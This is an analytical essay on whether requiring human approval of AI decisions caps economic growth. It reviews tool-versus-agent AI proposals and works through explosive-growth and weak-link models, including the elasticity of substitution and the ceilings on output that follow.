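# Growth ceilings of a tool AI economy with humans in every decision loop

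## The tool AI economy and the argument that its growth is capped

In a tool AI economy, artificial intelligence assists people but takes no consequential action without human direction and approval. Writers on AI safety call such systems tool AI and contrast them with autonomous agents, which pursue a task from start to finish without human approval and can therefore replace a worker. The difference is who authorises the action, so a tool may design molecules better than any chemist, provided that a person decides which to make.

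People who want to keep AI as a tool mostly fear losing control of systems that act on their own. The restriction also has an economic downside. If a person has to authorise each important decision, and the supply of people grows slowly, even an economy full of excellent tools might be limited by how fast people can approve decisions. The size of this downside depends on how fast such an economy could grow, how rich it could become, and what "human control" requires people to do. Advocates of human control differ widely on that last point.

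### Proposals and doubts

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, a critique of the research charity now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute hoped to design an AI with goals so safe that it could act on them freely. Karnofsky thought this reckless, and put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 percent even if a hundred of the best-qualified people had checked the design. He preferred an AI that would not act on its own.

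Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to decide what to do. He described tools and agents as two sets of instructions that both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a body of data. A tool then summarises the calculation for a user, including the likely effects of the action and its alternatives, while an agent carries out the action. He argued that because programmers can nearly always separate the calculation from the execution, people should picture advanced AI as working in tool mode by default, and that this mode would be extraordinarily useful. He did not expect every human check to last, since developers might, for instance, drop particular steps of human review over data collection once experience had shown that those steps worked as intended.

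The idea of tool AI came back in the 2020s as an alternative to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually all tasks at least as well as people. One advocate is Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. He told a technology conference in Lisbon in November 2024 that tool AI could bring an inspiring future without AGI. He called AGI "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable", according to Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024).

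The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes a longer case in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He proposes that governments cap the computation used to train and run AI, and hold developers strictly liable for systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence. In his account, tool AI is AI that does not combine all three. To keep it under human control, people stay "deeply and centrally involved" and do not delegate the key decisions. Where a system does act alone, its makers must guarantee limits on what it can do and give a justified numerical estimate of the probability of failure.

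Aguirre thinks "we may lose surprisingly little" by building tools instead of AGI. He argues that biologists and chemists with powerful tools can do the work that others would assign to a data centre full of artificial geniuses. He grants that cures for disease would take longer and calls this a real loss, but he thinks waiting is the better bet because humanity can still build AGI later if it learns to do so safely. On growth, he cites the economist Michael Webb's remark that GPT-4-generation models would be enough for 20 or 30 years of incredible economic growth. This is an informed judgement, but it leaves open how much more growth agents would have added.

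Aguirre also counts more systems as tools than the strict definition allows. A bot that bids in auctions acts alone, yet he places it among the least worrying systems because it is narrow. Web Summit's *The 95% AI*, a machine-written summary of a talk that Tegmark gave in 2025, lists self-driving cars as tools on similar grounds. Under these proposals, machines would still take many actions that nobody had approved. The caps on computation would also make AI less capable, and any output lost to weaker systems is separate from output lost to waiting for human approval.

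The best-known sceptic is the independent researcher Gwern, whose essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two reasons why the restriction would not hold. The economic reason rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the slowest remaining step comes to dominate. If a human overseer accounts for half of the delay in a trading firm's decisions, no improvement in the algorithm can make the firm more than twice as fast. As AI improves, the gain from removing the overseer grows, and the oversight itself may become less valuable. In "advanced chess", where human players work with chess programs, the humans at first added a great deal by choosing among the programs' suggested moves. Gwern writes that from about 2007, victories came increasingly from human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

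The other reason is intelligence, since a system that can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run and how long to compute will learn faster than one that waits for people to choose. Gwern also gives a short proof that agents never perform worse than tools. An agent can always behave as a tool by not acting, so it matches the tool where action is useless and beats it where action helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, and it compares only performance, not the harm an agent might do.

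Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the spread of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to persist. This is good reason to doubt that firms would follow a tool-only rule without enforcement, though it is weaker evidence of how much the rule would reduce output. A trading firm that doubles its speed takes profits from slower rivals and may add little to total output, so firms can have a strong incentive to resist a rule that would reduce total output only modestly.

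In November 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies argued publicly over this question. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that many people at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, think humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. She cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". He also said that people would want to stay in charge of many things even where they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should be okay with a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

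Amodei responded the same day. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He thought the report had blurred AI that governs society, which he rejects, with AI that completes a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He sees economic gains and saved lives in the second kind, with exceptions for severe job losses and for AI that builds its own successors without adequate supervision. He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating phrases such as "AI should be just a tool" while building much the same products as everyone else.

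Five days later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, urged nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his proposed guardrail, under which AI does what people want and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. A system could meet that standard and still take millions of actions that no person had seen beforehand.

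### Four strengths of the rule

An approval requirement is a rule that a human must authorise a decision before it takes effect. Such a rule can affect work throughout the day or hardly at all. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, treats a system's autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from its capability. A firm developing a drug for a lung disease illustrates how widely the possible choices vary.

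Suppose people only set the goals. The directors name the disease, the budget and the risk to patients they will accept. AI picks the biological target, designs and orders the molecules, hires hospitals to run the trials and applies for a licence. People have directed this work but approved none of it, so the system is an autonomous agent by the definition above.

Under project approval, people also authorise the large commitments: opening the programme, giving the first dose to a volunteer, and starting the big trial that determines whether the drug works. AI works alone between these approvals.

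With exception handling, AI runs the whole programme and stops for a person only when something falls outside agreed bounds, such as a sign of liver damage or a supplier doubling its price. How often it stops depends on where the firm sets the bounds and how reliably the system detects a breach. A very reliable system might interrupt people less often than project approval would.

When people approve every action, a chemist signs off on each synthesis and each order of reagents, and a doctor approves each change of dose. This version satisfies the definition of tool AI. Project approval and exception handling satisfy it only if every consequential decision reaches a person, and reasonable people will disagree about which decisions are consequential.

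Karnofsky's tool mode starts close to having humans approve every action and loosens with experience. Aguirre's insistence on human involvement in key decisions is closest to having humans approve projects, the British guardrail to having them handle exceptions, and Amodei's drug-designing AI to having them set goals.

The economic difference between these versions is large. Approval capacity is the number of decisions that the available people can review to a given standard in a given time. In an invented example, ten reviewers who each work 2,000 hours a year have 20,000 hours between them. If one drug programme involves 40,000 actions and a proper review takes half an hour, approving every action takes all ten reviewers a full year. If the firm instead has five gates per programme and spends 200 reviewer-hours on each gate, the same ten people can review 20 programmes a year. Faster AI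 changes neither figure unless it also shortens the reviews.

### Levels, growth rates and substitution

A cap on growth can mean a limit on the level of output, which is how much an economy produces in a year, or on the growth rate, which is the percentage by which output rises from one year to the next. Much of the disagreement about tool AI comes from confusing the two. If an economy grows at 2 percent a year and AI tools make it 50 percent more productive over ten years, growth runs at about 6 percent during those ten years and then falls back to 2 percent. The economy stays 50 percent richer than it would have been without the tools, but it grows no faster than before. A change that permanently raised growth from 2 to 3 percent would take about 42 years to produce the same 50 percent gain, but the gain would keep growing after that.

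A limit on human approval might therefore impose a level ceiling, the highest output that a given number of people can reach when automated tasks can be done without limit. Or it might hold down the long-run growth rate, the rate at which the economy grows once automation has done all it can. An economy with a level ceiling far above its present output can still grow fast for decades before reaching it.

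Lasting growth in output per person comes mainly from total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantity of labour and capital does not explain. If the drug firm learns a method that lets the same staff and laboratories produce twice as many drugs, its total factor productivity doubles. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Tobias Sytsma, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, gives the standard reasoning: each additional machine adds less than the one before, so an economy needs new ideas to keep growing, not just more capital. Ideas come from research, which people have done so far, and the number of researchers depends on population and training.

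The remaining term is the elasticity of substitution, which economists write as σ (sigma). It measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. The drug firm can find promising molecules by computer simulation or by testing them in dishes. The elasticity between these two tasks is high, because if simulation becomes cheap, the firm can do much more of it and far less testing in dishes. The elasticity between simulation and trials in patients is low, because simulation is a poor replacement for trials, and a million more candidate molecules are of little use to a firm that can test only three in patients.

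σ is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs shifts when their relative price changes by one percent. When σ is below one and a task becomes cheap, people do more of it, but by a smaller proportion than the fall in price, so its share of spending shrinks and the scarce task's share grows. Without more of the scarce task, output then stays below a finite limit however much of everything else people or machines do, so economists call the scarce task essential. When σ is one or higher, more of the cheap task can keep raising output without limit.

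### The argument in five premises

With these terms the case for a growth cap, and for its high cost, runs as follows.

1. Approval stays human. The approval requirement holds over time, and nobody lets AI authorise the decisions of other AI.
2. Approval is an essential task. More design, analysis or production cannot make up for a shortage of authorised decisions, just as more candidate molecules cannot make up for a trial that nobody has cleared.
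3. Approval capacity grows slowly. It depends on the number of competent people, the hours they work and the time that a sound review takes, and none of these improves at anything like the speed of AI.
4. No other constraint binds first. A binding constraint is the limit whose loosening would raise output now, and the premise is that human approval becomes that limit before laboratories, electricity, raw materials or the patience of trial volunteers.
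5. Full automation would escape the limit. If autonomous agents did all production and research, output could grow with the number of agents, which can multiply much faster than people; some models then predict explosive growth, about ten times today's rate or more.

The conclusion is that restricting an economy to tool AI forgoes a large amount of output compared with letting agents do the work.

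The first three premises are all needed to show that a limit exists, and the other two concern how much output is lost to it. Someone can consistently believe that human approval caps growth and that the cap reduces output only slightly. For example, if clinical trials take six years whoever authorises them, the reviewers could be idle half the time, and abolishing their jobs would bring hardly any drug to market sooner. Similarly, if AI agents also run into some task that nobody can speed up, both the tool economy and the agent economy would have a ceiling. The lost output would then be the difference between the two ceilings, which might be small.

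Which premise of the argument is weaker depends on how strict the rule is. If people must approve every action, approval very probably becomes scarce before anything else does, but people are also most tempted to evade the rule by handing approval to AI or signing without reading (rubber-stamp approval). If people approve only projects rather than individual actions, the rule is much easier to keep, but approval may never be the bottleneck.

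Published estimates of how much growth a tool AI economy gives up do not settle these questions, because they have to assume some of the answers. Sytsma compares a Tool World, where AI only raises the productivity of human workers and researchers, with an Agent World, where AI workers add to the human ones and can multiply. He finds that Agent World's economy is about 3.6 times larger by 2045. He calls its faster growth unsurprising, since his model defines Tool World as an economy held back by the growth of its human population. He uses American projections, in which population growth slows from about 0.7 percent a year in 2025 to 0.5 percent by 2045.

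## Why models with full automation predict explosive growth

Sytsma's Agent World outgrows his Tool World because its workers can multiply. The fifth premise extends that idea to all production and research. The reasoning predates modern AI and would apply to any machine that could do everything a worker does.

### Workers that an economy can build

An ordinary economy produces with capital (machines, buildings, computers) and labour. Capital grows when people invest part of what they produce, but doubling a country's income does not double its workforce. As capital grows, there are fewer workers to run each machine, so the returns to investment fall until investment only replaces what wears out.

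Now suppose that machines can do all the work, including building more machines. Labour becomes accumulable, which means that people can increase its stock by reinvesting output. Doubling the number of machines then doubles everything that production needs, so output doubles too:

Y = BK

Yearly output is Y = BK, where K is the stock of machines and B is the yearly output per unit of machinery. If people invest a share s of output and a share d of the machines wears out each year, output grows at the rate sB − d. This rate does not fall as the stock of machines grows.

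A hypothetical economy starts with 100 units of machinery that produce 100 units of output a year, so B is 1. Each year it invests 40 percent of its output and loses 10 percent of its machinery. In the first year it adds 40 units of machinery and loses 10, leaving 130, which produce 130 units of output the next year. The table compares it with an economy that has the same starting point and investment share but a fixed human workforce, so 1 percent more machinery raises output by only about a third of 1 percent. Technology does not change in either economy.

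| Year | Output with a fixed human workforce | Output when machines do all the work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 109 | 130 |
| 5 | 136 | 371 |
| 10 | 157 | 1,379 |
| Long run | 200 | No limit |

The 30 percent growth in the last column depends on the numbers chosen. If B were 0.4 and people invested a fifth of output, growth would be 8 percent before subtracting wear and tear. Full automation removes the diminishing returns, but growth is explosive only if a machine worker is cheap compared with what it produces.

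Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimate how cheap AI workers must be for growth to exceed 30 percent a year. In their model, people invest in AI workers and other capital, and technology does not improve. An AI worker must then cost less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output invested. They assume that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, which gives a cost of about $15,000 per worker at the hardware prices of the time. At that cost, an economy would need to invest about a fifth of its output, as Western countries have often done. But if the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, the cost rises to $150,000 and the economy would have to invest all its output. Hardware prices halve about every two and a half years, which would lower the cost per worker. However, the estimate leaves out robot bodies, and an industrial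 welding robot alone cost around $100,000.

### Machines that improve machines

So far B has been constant. If machines also do research, B can rise, and the growth rate rises with it. In the invented economy, if B rises by 5 percent a year, growth increases from 30 percent at the start to 55 percent ten years later.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review models of both kinds of automation. They find that automating production alone raises growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions, but automating research alone may not, because ideas get harder to find as technology advances. If people still had to produce the goods, then under a common estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find, automating research would raise long-run growth in output per person only from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. For a population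 growing at 0.6 percent a year, that is a rise from 0.2 to 0.3 percent a year.

Growth could still speed up for a long period along the way. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software matched the brain's efficiency, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The stock of chips has been doubling about every ten months. Such a burst of growth might also speed up the development of machines that automate production.

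When machines do both jobs and no natural resource runs short, the standard models predict hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises so fast that output becomes infinite on a finite date, called a singularity. No real economy could produce infinite output, so the result suggests that growth would accelerate until it met some limit that the models leave out.

### Where the forecasts come from

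Much of this literature builds on a 2019 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who treated AI as the latest stage in a long history of automation. They showed that automated research could produce a singularity under certain conditions. They also showed that essential tasks that are hard to improve could keep growth modest even when machines do nearly everything else (the Baumol effect).

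*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) defines explosive growth as 30 percent a year, a rate at which the world economy would double every two or three years instead of every 20 to 30. Davidson starts from the historical record, in which world growth first exceeded 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. One explanation for this acceleration is a loop in which more ideas led to more output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke in the late nineteenth century, when richer families began to have fewer children, and growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady since. AI workers would restart this loop, because higher output can pay for more of them.

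Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, he put the probability at about 30 percent if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. They themselves estimate about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They also cite an early model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which growth rises from 4.3 percent a year to near the rate at which computing improves, about 40 percent.

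These figures are judgements about whether the models apply. The historical loop fits the broad pattern, but the early data are poor, and the models have to describe an economy unlike any economists have observed. The simplest and most secure claim is that an economy that can manufacture its workforce does not face the limit that has held back investment-led growth so far.

### Growth at the speed of compute

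A calmer forecast comes from Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*. In his model either people or computers can do any piece of work, and the amount done is

L + Q/α

where L is the human labour assigned to it, Q is the computing power (compute) assigned to it, and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human labour. AGI arrives when every α is finite, though some may be enormous. The total supply of compute then keeps growing without limit.

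Restrepo divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if output can't grow forever unless the amount of that work also grows or its value rises without limit. He suggests that energy production, logistics, science and decision making may be bottlenecks. Supplementary work is useful, but the economy can keep growing while the amount of this work stays fixed and its price stays moderate. Hospitality, crafts and customer support may be supplementary.

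He proves that the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work. Suppose that computers did half of the bottleneck tasks and people did the rest. As compute grew, the computers' half would produce more while the human half produced the same amount, so further compute in the computers' half would add less and less to total output. Moving some compute to the human tasks would raise output more. This shift continues until computers do at least part of every bottleneck task.

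From then on, a person doing bottleneck work is worth the compute that she saves. Leaving supplementary work aside, output becomes

Y = A(Q + H)

where H is the whole human workforce, measured by the compute that would replace it, and A converts compute into output. Compute and people used to multiply each other's productivity, and now they simply add up. As Q grows and H does not, output becomes very nearly proportional to compute, which is the equation Y = BK again with compute as the machines. Labour's share of income falls towards zero, even though wages in total are higher than before AGI if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources.

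Automated science raises growth further. If compute grows at a rate g, output grows at g(1 + 1/β), where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a β of 3 and compute growing at 30 percent a year, output would grow at 40 percent a year.

Restrepo stresses that this need not cause a growth explosion, because that would require an explosion in compute. But he takes the growth rate of compute as given, while in the models above people can speed it up by spending some of their growing output on more chips. Steady growth of 40 percent would also count as explosive by Davidson's definition. Restrepo's result is therefore evidence against a singularity, but it supports the weaker claim in the fifth premise that output could grow with the number of agents.

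### The condition for an explosion

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model two feedback loops. In the technological loop, better AI software helps researchers design better chips, and better chips run more AI researchers, who improve the software again. In the economic loop, better technology raises output, and people invest part of the extra output in chips, laboratories and further research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

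A version with a single research sector, which Trammell and Korinek set out, shows how the loops combine. Growth accelerates without limit if

ξ / (1 − α) > β

In this formula, α (not Restrepo's α) is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1 percent, ξ is the matching figure for capital in research, and β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. A 1 percent improvement in technology raises output by 1/(1 − α) percent once people have reinvested the gains. That extra output speeds up research by ξ/(1 − α) percent, but the next idea is harder to find, which slows research by β percent. If the first effect is larger, each improvement makes the next one come sooner.

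Suppose α is a third, roughly its value today, and β is 3. Even if research is fully automated (ξ = 1), the left side is only 1.5 and growth does not explode. If automation in production raises α to 0.7, the left side rises to 3.3 and growth explodes. Erdil and Besiroglu find a similar threshold, at 0.68.

The threshold can be far lower in a model with several sectors, because the figure of 3 is an average for the whole economy and research on computing has had much higher returns. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a plain-language account of the model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, reports that automating 13 percent of tasks in every sector is enough. Growth rises steeply before that point, and automating 8 percent is enough to double its long-run rate. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating a task in the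 production of final goods.

In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues based on recent trends in AI, automating all software research but only 5 percent of tasks in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. They call the calculation a rough illustration and say that it leaves out bottlenecks. They add that an economy just past the threshold might take many decades to explode.

The strength of the loops is also quite uncertain. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that software improvements alone could sustain acceleration at about 50 percent, compared with 65 percent for improvements in chip technology alone and 80 percent for expanding chip production alone. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) leaves an empirical estimate of the acceleration condition, with economic feedback included, to future work. The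 six-year figure is what the equations produce for one choice of numbers, and I would not use it as a forecast.

### Objections that have nothing to do with approval

Some economists doubt that more researchers, human or artificial, would speed up discovery much. Many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so doubling the staff need not double the pace. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* applies this point to AI research. In the extreme case that Trammell and Korinek describe, technology has a maximum rate of improvement however many researchers work on it, and automation only brings the economy closer to that maximum. They note that this problem may limit AI systems less than people, because a larger budget can buy one larger, better connected system instead of more separate minds.

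The philosopher Toby Ord makes a related point about how long each cycle of the feedback loop takes. He shows that a singularity is harder to reach than recent economic models imply, and that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in finite time.

Another objection is that automating research could reduce firms' incentive to fund it. An invention earns a firm profits until a rival produces something better. If automated research brought the rival's product within weeks, the invention might not repay its cost. Aghion, Jones and Jones give an example in which partly automating research lowers growth.

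These arguments are mainly objections to the research loop. Trammell and Korinek find that if machines did all production, growth would accelerate even if technology improved only at a constant rate, because the machines would keep multiplying. Objections to the production loop therefore matter more for the fifth premise. One is that land, energy or minerals might run short, although natural resources now account for less than 5 percent of income. Another is that automation might arrive slowly. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that even a ten-thousandfold rise in output over 80 years would not be explosive, since it is only about 12 percent growth a year. They think a delay of 30 to 40 years is the slowest plausible case.

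The economic data available to Trammell and Korinek in 2025 showed that growth was not accelerating and that capital and labour still complemented each other. This is weaker evidence against explosive growth than it seems, because a feedback loop that starts in research would produce few early signs in national statistics. In a survey that Davidson reports, economists expected output per person to grow by an average of 2.1 percent a year until 2100, and all of them thought it 90 percent likely that the rate would stay below 5 percent. These forecasts are also weaker evidence than they seem, because few of the economists specialised in such long-term forecasting and nobody had asked them to consider advanced AI.

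### What happens when the law reserves a task for people

The 13 percent threshold and the six-year simulation both assume an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks, so no human task is essential. Output in the simulation can therefore grow toward infinity while people still do 95 percent of the tasks outside software research. Under this assumption, requiring human approval would slow growth but not necessarily cap it, though a strict requirement would also forbid the fully automated software research that the simulation starts with.

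If the elasticity is below one, the human tasks hold output back. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti find that AI-driven growth then trails off. Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks are important, but argue that the prediction of explosive growth still holds if further tasks are automated fast enough.

Suppose people do 16 percent of all tasks and automation halves this share every few years, to 8 percent, then 4, then 2. After each halving, the same workforce can put twice as much labour into each task it still does. These tasks can therefore produce more without more workers, so total output can keep growing.

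Now suppose that the law reserves approval for people, and that approval makes up 2 percent of tasks. The share of tasks done by people halves as before until it reaches 2 percent. The law then prevents the further automation that would offset the bottleneck, however capable the AI has become. Everyone already works in approval by that point, so no more people can move into it from other tasks. Unless the workforce grows or each reviewer gets through more decisions, the amount of approval stays fixed and output approaches a ceiling.

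Growth could still be explosive on the way to that ceiling if the ceiling is high and automation is quick. Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth could quite plausibly fail to occur if a quarter of tasks still required humans and the elasticity were about a third, though they regard both figures as unfavourable assumptions. They call required human supervision an "artificial bottleneck" and doubt that governments could enforce rules requiring it for decades, given the rewards for breaking them.

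In Restrepo's model, the same law makes α infinite for approval, since no amount of compute is allowed to replace the person. Output is no longer proportional to compute if approval is a bottleneck, but the law has little effect on output if approval is supplementary. Restrepo's examples don't settle which case applies, since he lists decision making as a possible bottleneck and judicial work, in which people also rule on what others propose, as possibly supplementary.

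## How one human-only task limits the level of output

When the law reserves approval for people, the ceiling on output depends on how much of production is approval, how well other work can substitute for it, and whether people displaced by AI can become reviewers. If approval makes up 5 percent of all tasks, the ceiling under common assumptions could be anywhere from about 4 to 400 times the output of an economy without automation.

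### Tasks as weak links

The second premise, that approval is an essential task, fits models in which the scarcest task limits output. Economists call such tasks weak links. Michael Kremer named an early model after O-rings, the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat output as a combination of many tasks. If all tasks are equally important, their production function is

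Y = [average of Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where Yᵢ is the amount of task i that people and machines carry out. Within a task, a machine can replace a worker completely. Between tasks, replacement is hard, because σ is below one. That makes the inner exponent negative, so a neglected task adds a large number to the average and pulls output down, while an unlimited task adds zero.

An invented economy has 100 workers and 20 equal tasks, one of which is approval. Five workers do each task, and the amount of each task done, Yᵢ, is 1. If σ is 0.5, the exponents become −1, and output is one divided by the average of 1/Yᵢ. That average is initially 1, so output starts at 1.

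Now machines do unlimited amounts of the 19 other tasks. The reciprocals of those amounts fall to zero, the average reciprocal falls to 1/20, and output rises to 20, with the 95 displaced workers idle. If they all become reviewers, approval rises from 1 to 20, the average falls to 1/400, and output reaches 400.

The same steps work for any σ below one, and they give

Y = 20^(σ/(1−σ)) × amount of approval

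Once everything else is unlimited, output rises and falls in exact proportion to approval. Better machines add nothing unless they help people approve more.

### Whether displaced workers can become reviewers

Jones and Tonetti derive the ceiling for an economy in which people stay where they are. Output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where s is the share of costs that the automated tasks account for before they become unlimited. In the invented economy every task costs the same, so s is 0.95.

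Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives the ceiling for an economy in which everyone moves to the tasks that remain human:

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here α is the share of equal tasks that are automated. Tadepalli's model describes AI research and is used to work out when that research could speed itself up. But the formula also follows from the whole-economy model in Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019). *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* spreads all the workers evenly over the tasks machines cannot yet do.

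With approval at 5 percent of tasks, the two formulas give these ceilings, as multiples of output in an economy where people do everything:

| σ | People stay where they are | Everyone moves to approval |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 42 |
| 0.3 | 3.6 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 400 |
| 0.61 | 108 | about 2,170 |

Moving everyone to approval always multiplies the ceiling by 20, because 100 reviewers approve 20 times as much as five. The full gain requires displaced workers, such as bricklayers and nurses, to review as effectively as the people who already do it. If only half of the 95 displaced workers could learn the job, the ceiling at σ = 0.3 would be about 38.

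When σ is close to zero, every unit of output takes a fixed amount of every task. If people stay where they are, unlimited machines are then worth nothing, since the economy still has only enough approval for its old output. If people move, the result is Amdahl's law, the rule behind Gwern's argument that a human overseer would slow a trading firm down. The law gives the speed-up of a whole job as

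1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

where p is the share of the original time that goes to the improvable steps and k is how many times faster those steps become. A job of 20 hours that includes one hour of approval can never take less than one hour, so a worker can finish at most 20 jobs in the time that one used to take.

Amdahl's law therefore gives a pessimistic ceiling when people can change jobs. It assumes no substitution between tasks, and any substitution raises the ceiling above 20. If people can't change jobs and σ is 0.3, the ceiling is below 20.

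In Jones and Tonetti's examples, people still do some of the work. Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP. If machines could supply unlimited software, GDP would rise by 2 percent at σ = 0.5 and by less than 1 percent at σ = 0.3. If machines could supply unlimited cognitive work of every kind, which they put at a third of GDP, GDP would rise by about 18 percent at σ = 0.3 and more than triple at σ = 0.75.

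The Conversable Economist post *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) uses a later version of the example, in which cognitive work accounts for half of all inputs and replacing it raises GDP by 19 percent. The formula gives the same figure when σ is 0.2.

These gains are small partly because the displaced workers produce nothing afterwards. In the example with an 18 percent gain, cognitive workers earn half of all wages. If they moved into the remaining human work and did it as well as the people already doing it, they would double the labour available for it. The same production function then gives a gain of about 48 percent, before anyone builds more machines for them to use.

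In the slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) illustrates how making 17 of a chain's 20 links infinitely strong may have modest effects. The size of the effect again depends on whether people move. At σ = 0.3, output rises by a factor of 2.3 if they stay with their old links and 15 if they all move to the three weak ones. Jones and Tonetti also use the lower formula, which assumes workers stay put, for an economy in which machines never learn 5 percent of tasks. But elsewhere in their paper, automation concentrates workers on fewer tasks and makes them more productive, which implies the higher formula.

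In a tool AI economy, the limit on output probably lies between the two figures and rises towards the higher one over time. At first, most displaced workers would lack the knowledge to judge a drug trial or a bridge design. Over a generation, schools and universities could train many more reviewers, though some people would never be good at it.

### The evidence on σ

Both ceilings are extremely sensitive to σ, and no one has measured σ for approval. Economists have mostly measured how easily capital substitutes for labour. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many such studies with an average estimate of 0.3, as well as estimates of 0.5 to 0.7 by Oberfield and Raval and 0.4 to 0.5 by Young. They use 0.3 in their own model. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critique of their work, reports that Jones now uses 0.2.

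Jones and Tonetti treat estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour as an upper bound on σ, the elasticity between tasks. When machines become cheaper, firms buy more of the tasks that machines already do and also shift some tasks from people to machines. The estimates include both responses, but σ measures only how well one task can substitute for another. This reasoning applies especially well to an approval requirement, because the law would forbid firms from giving that task to machines.

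Jones and Tonetti also look at what businesses pay for computing. A chip today holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet the share of income that went to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses should have shifted an ever larger share of their spending to it. The falling share is good evidence that computing and the rest of production have been complements so far, although most of that computing could not do a worker's whole job.

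Tadepalli uses a higher value, 0.61, from Epoch AI's model of automation, which allows values from 0.17 to 0.83. Other models of AI and growth use 0.5 or 0.67. Tadepalli says that nobody has estimated σ for the tasks that make up AI research. The nearest evidence is a study by Whitfill and Wu of how well computing power substitutes for researchers. Their estimate is 2.58 when they count all the computing that research uses, and about zero when they count experiments at the scale of the largest models. These results are so far apart that they do little to show whether the ceiling is closer to 4 or 400.

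Some evidence points to values above one, at which the ceiling disappears. Using data for nine European countries from 1996 to 2020, Jerbashian finds in *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital* that traditional capital complements labour, but that information technology and intellectual property together substitute for it. The second kind of capital resembles AI much more than a lathe or a warehouse does. However, Jerbashian measures the elasticity between capital and labour, which may be high because software took over tasks from people. That would not mean those tasks could make up for missing approval.

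Barnett argues on theoretical grounds that the elasticity of substitution between remote and other work is high, so a huge supply of remote workers, such as AI could provide, would raise output enormously. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* replies that an elasticity measured across the whole economy today cannot show whether a bottleneck exists. For example, a hospital that replaced half of its appointments with video calls might appear to have a high elasticity, but it would still need someone in the room for surgery. The measurement would not reveal this until the hospital had moved everything else online.

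Barnett's critic has the stronger argument about approval. Approving decisions is now a small enough part of what people do that the economy has never had to run with approval as its only scarce input. Estimates based on past data cover modest changes in the mix of inputs, whereas the ceiling applies when nearly every input is unlimited.

Whether σ is just above or just below one also makes little practical difference. At σ = 0.9, if people stay in their current tasks, the formula puts the ceiling at about 500 billion times the starting output, which is too high to matter. Premise 2 meaningfully restricts growth only if σ is well below one, as most of the estimates suggest it is.

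### Why approval differs from other tasks

A law that requires human approval creates a human bottleneck. Jones describes a technical one in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, where computers can invert a matrix very quickly but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. A better computer might learn to make that choice, but it would not remove a legal duty to have a person authorise it.

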